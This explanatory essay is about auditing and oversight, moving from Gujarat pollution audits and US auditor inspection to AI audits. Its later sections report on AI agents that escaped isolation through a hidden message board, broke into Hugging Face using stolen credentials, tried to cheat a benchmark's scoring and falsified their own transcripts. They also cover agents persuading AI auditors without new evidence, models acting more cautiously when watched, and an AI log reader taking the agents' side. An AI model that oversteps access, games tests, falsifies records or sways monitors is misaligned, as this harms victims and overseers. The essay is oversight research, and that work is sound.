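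Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the reforms would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor. In the example of the auditor with a $1 million client, a back-check rate of 20% would reduce the penalty needed to deter lying from $20 million to $5 million, if every back-check of a false report exposed it. Random assignment would remove the $1 million motive, but the auditor could still save money by staying at home and inventing the numbers.

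Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when this pay began. But the timing was not randomised, and 27 audit firms were taking part by then, compared with 18 in the first year. The evidence for back-checks alone is even weaker. After the colleges back-checked some plants under the old system, the auditors of those plants began to report more accurately, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

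Back-checks serve much the same purpose as Rahman's planted cases. Duflo and colleagues note that pollution varies somewhat at random, so an auditor who doesn't measure it can't know what a back-check will find. Back-checks would often suit an AI auditor's work too. If the auditor reports that managers approved 290 out of 300 emails, a second auditor can interview the managers again about 60 of those emails.

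To copy the experiment, a government would need a lasting source of money, since the researchers raised the central pool for the study. It could charge AI companies a fixed fee and pay the auditors itself. The result might still differ, because there is a standard procedure for measuring a chemical in waste water, while two competent auditors can disagree about whether an AI model is safe.

### Inspecting the accountants

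In the United States, public companies still hire their own auditors, but a separate body inspects those auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created this body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It is a private non-profit corporation. According to Duflo and colleagues, it decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, also wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

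The board inspects an audit firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Its inspectors select some of the firm's audits and examine the working papers. This is a weaker test than a Gujarat back-check. The inspectors mostly review the auditor's file and don't measure the client's finances again, so a poor audit may pass if it is well documented.

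Inspections do seem to improve audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the US audit oversight board inspect audit firms on their territory. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. He found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls more often. Governments didn't decide at random whether to admit the inspectors, so other differences between countries may explain part of this.

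The inspectors can fail too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG could then review and improve those files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC penalised KPMG in 2019.

The SEC also oversees the board. It appoints the board's members, can remove them, and approves the board's budget and rules. A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so an audit firm can't cut that funding after a bad inspection. The president nominates the SEC's commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Voters elect both, so the chain of oversight ends with voters, which is one of the places Hurwicz thought it could stop.

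Voters and politicians don't always want stricter inspections. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board that inspects auditors and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. Oversight that ultimately depends on politicians is only as strong as they want it to be, and most voters probably have no opinion about audit inspections until a large company collapses.

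### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must commission an independent audit every year, post the report on its website and notify applicants. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the company or the outcome, but the employer chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

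The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and relies on applicants to read the ratios and avoid employers with poor ones.

The auditor has a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit can also exclude data from certain periods if the report discloses this. Employers usually lease the software from another company, so neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the model's workings or training data.

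For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

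A missing report could therefore mean that the employer doesn't use such software, that it thinks its use is exempt, or that it is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance". An investigator has the same problem with an incomplete log.

Nearly all the reports that employers did publish gave ratios above 0.8, which is suspiciously good. Perhaps the software was fair, but employers with bad results had a strong reason not to publish them. The maximum fine under this law is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published report that suggests discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. An employer may therefore rationally prefer not to commission an audit at all.

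Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, which included only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law may have affected other employers. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the software altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Their avoidance doesn't show that hiring became fairer, because no law requires the same disclosures about human recruiters.

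The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcing the law, but it depended on complaints and had no power under the law to look for violations itself. *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints as of its publication. Applicants were unlikely to complain because few could know that an employer had used software covered by the law.

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, then examined the department. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department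 agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

New York therefore had somebody to check the regulator, and the check found faults. But it came almost two and a half years after the law took effect, and better enforcement has limited effect while employers decide whether the law applies to them. In Gujarat, the regulator at least knew which plants existed and roughly what they discharged.

### California's register of auditors

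California's laws regulate the auditors of AI systems but don't require most companies to hire one. AB 1405 sets minimum rules for auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier for those with proven expertise. Both cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits, but only for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

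Under AB 1405, anyone who conducts such an audit from January 2029 must register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises the rules on independence. Auditors can't take a job if a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state Attorney General.

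SB 813 lets the agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these auditors to accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. This prevents a company from paying a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't remove the $1 million motive in the earlier example, because a company that dislikes a report can pay the full fee and hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Gujarat's old rules included similar safeguards and limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but auditors still wrote false reports.

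The agency could do better when it writes the detailed criteria. It must create procedures for suspending auditors over misrepresentations in their reports, conflicts of interest or doubtful competence. But someone usually has to repeat part of an audit to discover a misrepresentation, and SB 813 doesn't require anyone to do so. The designated auditors must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on their methods and funding. These reports may reveal conflicts of interest but probably not false findings.

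Companies may want audits for protection in court. If a company is sued over harm caused by its AI, SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could persuade careful companies to pay for a thorough audit, but a careless company would want the cheapest document that looks good to a judge, much as the Gujarat plants wanted a cheap report for the regulator. The other side's lawyers can attack a poor audit, so its value to the company would partly depend on how well those lawyers understand it.

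The table compares who controls the auditor in these systems:

| System | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who accredits the auditor | Who inspects the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | State regulator | State regulator, but very little |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central pool | State regulator | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
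| Listed US companies | The company | The company | Oversight board | Oversight board |
| New York hiring software | The employer | The employer | Nobody | Nobody routinely |
| California | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, after an alleged violation |

California may go further. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for the higher tier by May 2027, instead of the original deadline of January 2028. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing auditors inside the leading AI companies and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

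The federal government has preferred self-regulation. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and signed an accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that chose a lenient auditor would not be breaking any law.

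External audits can also differ widely in how closely they examine a company. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of leading AI companies, has proposed four assurance levels that would help customers and regulators see how much an audit can establish. The lowest is close to the limited outside testing that companies already allow, while the highest is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty. But even an auditor with very deep access can depend on the company for next year's fee, so who chooses and pays the auditor has to be decided separately.

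### Auditors with a desk at the company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed on 12 September that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them. He wanted the industry to slow down how fast it makes its models more capable, and evaluators on the premises could confirm that it had. At Anthropic, they would get access similar to that of the company's own risk teams, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

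Embedding evaluators in AI companies would address the weakness in New York, where auditors typically can't see inside the software. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to staff matters more than access to data. In his view, an auditor given a million documents can do no more than one given none. An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer which documents matter.

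However, working alongside the staff may make evaluators less independent. Chiodo expects them to go for drinks with their new colleagues on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither offers a measurement, but the effect is plausible, and it could happen even if the company had no control over the evaluators' pay. Rotating them every few months would reduce the problem, although each new group would need time to learn how the company works.

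Embedded evaluators are also hard to accredit or inspect because, as Krywko notes, there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. A back-check in Gujarat repeated a defined measurement, but if a second team of evaluators reached a different conclusion about a model, it might be more accurate than the first or might have asked different questions.

The model may also behave differently for an evaluator. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but told them they were dealing with different users. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator working inside an AI company could therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Similarly, Gujarat's plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls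 harder on those days.

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. Records of ordinary use are better evidence than tests of how a model normally behaves, but evaluators have to simulate a rare emergency to find out what the model would do in one.

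### Who decides what the public reads

An independent evaluator's findings won't help the public much if the company can stop their publication. Amodei said evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish, but the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. An opinion piece in Financial Express says OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. Since both companies accept the principle, the dispute is mainly over the exceptions and who applies them.

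Some redactions are reasonable, since a full report on a case like the Medicare breach could help somebody repeat it. Even the Financial Express piece, which is highly critical of AI companies, accepts that an evaluator shouldn't publish instructions for misusing a model in the name of transparency. If companies had no right to protect such details, they would probably let evaluators see less, which would leave fewer findings to publish.

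Critics think a right to redact concedes too much to the company. Chiodo says a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, even if the company presents them as technical.

The exception for proprietary information seems the hardest to defend, because nearly everything about an unreleased model is proprietary. If an evaluator found that an agent began hiding its failures after the company changed how it trained the model, the company could honestly call the training method a trade secret and remove it from the report. The report would still include the unfavourable finding, as Amodei promised, but readers would not learn that a decision by the company had caused the behaviour.

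The Financial Express piece proposes a compromise in which evaluators would control their technical conclusions, while companies could correct errors, supply more evidence and identify details that would create a credible security risk. An independent reviewer with security expertise would then decide what to withhold. The public version would still contain the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and a record of any serious disagreement.

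Somebody would have to choose and pay this reviewer, so the problem of independence would arise again on a smaller scale. But the reviewer's job is much narrower than an audit and easier to check, because a regulator with both versions of a report can see exactly what is missing.

Under SB 813, a designated auditor that redacts its annual report to the state must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule could apply when a company redacts an evaluator's report, so that a court could later compare the two versions. The evaluator could also give a regulator a hash of the full report on the day it was finished, which would make any later changes detectable.

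## AI systems as readers of the logs

Even an evaluator who works inside an AI company and can open every transcript has time to read only a few. In August 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to three investigators. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

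If the transcripts averaged only 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each one. The three investigators would need about 22 years of full-time work to read them all once, even though nearly all of this material came from a single week.

A language model can read much faster. By their last visit, the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read the whole collection in under seven minutes on the same assumption, so they could reread it whenever they had a new question. When they discovered late in their work that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, they wrote new instructions and had a model search everything for further cases. They ran twelve such searches and used about $400,000 worth of computing in total.

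A company can also have a model read logs while its agents are still running. OpenAI's technical report on the same incident describes models that examine agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Monitoring that fast might have caught the Medicare breach on the day it happened.

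Speed doesn't help if the model misreads the logs. OpenAI reran one of its review models on some transcripts from the incident and reports, as a preliminary result, that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This result is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer that flagged every action would score even higher.

### Talking an auditor round

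An AI auditor can also read the evidence correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment on whether an AI system can change an AI auditor's verdict without giving it new evidence.

The experiment had 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents in which developers describe how well a model works). In each case, one model, the actor, made a decision and put together the evidence for it. The evidence was always slightly too weak to satisfy the policy. A second model audited the decision and recorded a private verdict. In most versions, the actor then replied to the auditor's concerns and the auditor gave a final verdict.

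In one example, the actor wanted to certify a model for release. The model had passed overall but did poorly at supporting small businesses, and the policy required the company to disclose such a weakness or have an approved plan for it. The auditor noticed that the evidence showed neither. The actor conceded this but argued that it was reasonable to certify the model with a disclosure and leave the weakness to later testing.

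Replies like this changed a suspicious verdict to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats" in 12% of cases, even though the actor had supplied no new evidence. When the actor couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly accepted none of 25 decisions. If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, the chance of seeing no wrong acceptances in 25 decisions would be only about 4%, so the replies probably made a difference.

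Strange Loop Canon then reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or a polished explanation in place of evidence. The reminder cut the rate from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures were mostly in the model-card cases, especially where the actor could read the auditor's full reasons. An actor that knows what the auditor doubts can tailor its reply to that doubt, so auditors might do better to keep their reasons private until the verdict is final.

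These percentages may not apply to other auditors, and the post doesn't name the models. The cases were borderline by design, so some of the "compliant with caveats" verdicts may be defensible. The post suggests a rule that an auditor who objects that evidence is missing can withdraw the objection only after receiving the evidence or explaining why it is no longer needed. It admits that a strict version of this rule would also block legitimate clarification, because people sometimes have good reason to change their minds when someone analyses the same facts differently.

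Transcripts usually include the agent's written reasoning, so a model that reads one gets the agent's justification along with its actions, even if the company stops its agents from replying to auditors. Removing the reasoning would prevent this, but the auditor would lose some of the best evidence of what influenced the agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR and Redwood's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a much larger test of AI reviewers. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

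OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but some found that they could leave messages for each other in a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly hoped to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so they could cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

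On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious network activity. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders handling incidents still didn't recognise how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board.

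The people who investigated the alert on 27 June already understood roughly what the agents were doing, so a better reader of the logs would not have made much difference. They needed a rule that made stopping the run the default. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It also claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood didn't check this claim, and it is easier for a monitor to detect an incident that its designers have already studied.

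OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July, when the two companies compared records. An alert on 19 July that seemed unrelated led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's software service.

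This was strong evidence because the two companies had kept their records separately and because nobody had to judge what an agent meant. Hugging Face's records were so detailed that it could count roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI had held transcripts of the attack for about a week by then, but had not connected them with the break-in.

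### Whether the transcripts were complete

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI covered the $400,000 of computing with free credits. Besides the transcripts, they had a copy of the message board, which held about 1.2 million entries. Many were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

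The investigators had both the transcripts and the messages on the board, so they could test one against the other. On the second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their writers in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them.

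The investigators' small sample had shown that most of the evidence was missing. OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI chose the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

The investigators then drew another 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July and had a model search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript stopped too early or had lost some activity when the agent's computing environment was reset, and it could not trace the remaining message.

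Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. These estimates are reasonable, but a sample of 100 messages leaves some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to almost 100% for the share of messages whose author is in the collection, and from about 86% to 97% for the share whose exact action is in the collection.

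The test could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board, because the final search would not have selected its transcript and the sample could not have included any messages from it. The investigators found agents communicating elsewhere, though they think this was a small share of the total.

OpenAI also held both records. The investigators could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They relied on OpenAI's statement that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign of redaction.

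A further weakness of the message board copy is that OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control of the system that stored the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they think the agents probably didn't change much. If someone outside OpenAI had held a hash of the board from 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether messages posted by then had been changed.

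### Falsified entries

The agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total. They wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had cheated. They rarely mentioned deceiving people in their reasoning.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They can't rule out a more ambitious falsification, because it might leave nothing to find. But they argue that agents would probably have tried larger but still detectable falsifications first, and they found none of these.

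Automatic logs are trustworthy only if the program that writes them runs somewhere the agent can't interfere with it. Otherwise, an AI reader could understand a transcript fully and still reach the wrong conclusion because the agent had tampered with the record.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave to METR and Redwood. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. An outsider could settle the question by comparing the monitors' logs with the 96 transcripts.

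### A reader that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for METR and Redwood, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. For each of the twelve searches, the investigators described a kind of behaviour and told Sol to list the relevant entries, explain them and rate their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions.

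The investigators checked what they could, but the passages were hard to understand out of context. The model got through the transcripts, but it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of it.

Sol made several mistakes that the investigators eventually caught:

- It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
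- It reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- Its search for agents that had thought about alerting a human returned ten cases, only three to six of which were real.
- Its search for falsified entries missed some by the agent that had started the message board, which the investigators knew about from other analysis.

An earlier search for deception had also missed the falsified entries. The share of agents that Sol classified as interested in tampering depended heavily on how strictly it applied the criteria. It was about 20% in one search and around 50% in looser searches that included some other forms of cheating.

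Some of the mistakes favoured the agents. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent review the episode, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

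Wijk and colleagues say Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This resembles the result in Strange Loop Canon's experiment, except that the agents Sol read about didn't have to reply to anyone. Sol may have been responding to the justifications those agents had already written in their transcripts.

The investigators also considered whether Sol might have lied to them. They noticed no specific case of lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one. They also worry that reading about agents colluding could have made Sol more likely to collude.

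These problems matter less for findings that a person can easily check. An investigator can check Sol's claim that an agent wrote a certain message by opening the transcript at that point. But nobody can confirm in this way that something never happened. Wijk and colleagues report that none of the agents they found thinking about alerting a human went on to do it, and that agents showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to deceive people. Those conclusions depend on Sol having missed nothing important, and a reader that was protecting the agents would report the same things.

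Wijk and colleagues still think the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes. But at 100 hours per transcript, three people would have finished about 30 of the 1,300 in six months. With more time, the team could have checked Sol's work much better, but they would still have needed an AI to read the transcripts.

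### What OpenAI let the investigators see and publish

Shortly before the investigation, METR had proposed that independent researchers should investigate serious incidents, and had described the access they would need. The Decoder summarises the proposal. The table compares it with what METR and Redwood got:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
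| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the board's activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | No investigation of how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI said it had shut down the research model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The shutdown may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI in advance also didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

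OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but it agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained the research model.

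OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators made changes to structure, emphasis and tone in response. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a removal.

Critics object that a report isn't independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether the investigators may come back. Taking no payment removes one reason to be lenient, but an organisation like METR also needs access. METR may want OpenAI to invite it back after the next incident, much as Gujarat's auditors wanted the factories to hire them again. Some critics want the law to give investigators the same kind of access as crash investigators.

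METR openly acknowledges in the report that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after an incident. It says these concerns influenced judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but that the investigators stand by their substantive claims.

The report contains findings embarrassing to OpenAI and describes its own weaknesses in detail, which counts against the company having controlled its conclusions. The statement about redactions is also useful, because the people who made it had seen the unredacted version. But readers can't tell how much the changes in emphasis and tone softened the report. With a legal right of access, METR would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

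### Checking the AI reader

People can check an AI reader's work by reading a random sample of the logs. The sample has to include logs the model did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed violations. Suppose a model flags 96 of 1,300 transcripts for a violation. People then read a random 60 of the remaining 1,204 and find violations in three, or 5%, so the model probably missed about 60 in total.

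Reading those 60 transcripts in full would take one person 6,000 hours, or about three years. It is more practical to check small claims against a reliable record, as the investigators did with the times of actions. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so Sol helped estimate the times from clues such as the date on a web server's response. The investigators then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

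They also ran an automated test on about 139,000 known times, hiding each one and estimating it from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, but clues to the time tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covered the easiest parts of the transcripts. Even so, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. A large test can therefore be less informative than it looks if it includes few of the hardest cases.

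Planted cases work well for testing AI readers, because a company can insert hundreds of them without paying people to review them. If investigators hide 200 known violations in a collection of logs and the model finds 170, they can estimate that it catches roughly 80% to 90% of similar violations. The falsified entries that METR and Redwood have confirmed would make realistic test cases.

Planted cases could also reveal whether an agent's explanations sway the model reading the logs. Investigators could prepare two versions of a transcript, identical except that one omits the agent's justification. If the model calls the actions malicious only when the justification is missing, it is giving the agent's account too much weight. But a model that recognises a planted transcript might judge it more strictly than a real one, so good results wouldn't prove that the model was honest.

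Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk that the model reading the logs favors copies of itself. The main obstacle is confidentiality, because OpenAI would not want to send a competitor transcripts that contain trade secrets, stolen credentials and Hugging Face's private data. Investigators could instead run an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises. It might be less capable than Sol, but it could provide a second opinion, and the investigators could focus their own reading on passages where the two models disagreed. They would still miss problems that both models overlooked.

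The investigators would also need the right to choose which model reads the logs. In this case, OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the model that read them and the credits to run it. Even if Sol was honest, outsiders had to trust OpenAI for both the evidence and most of the reading.
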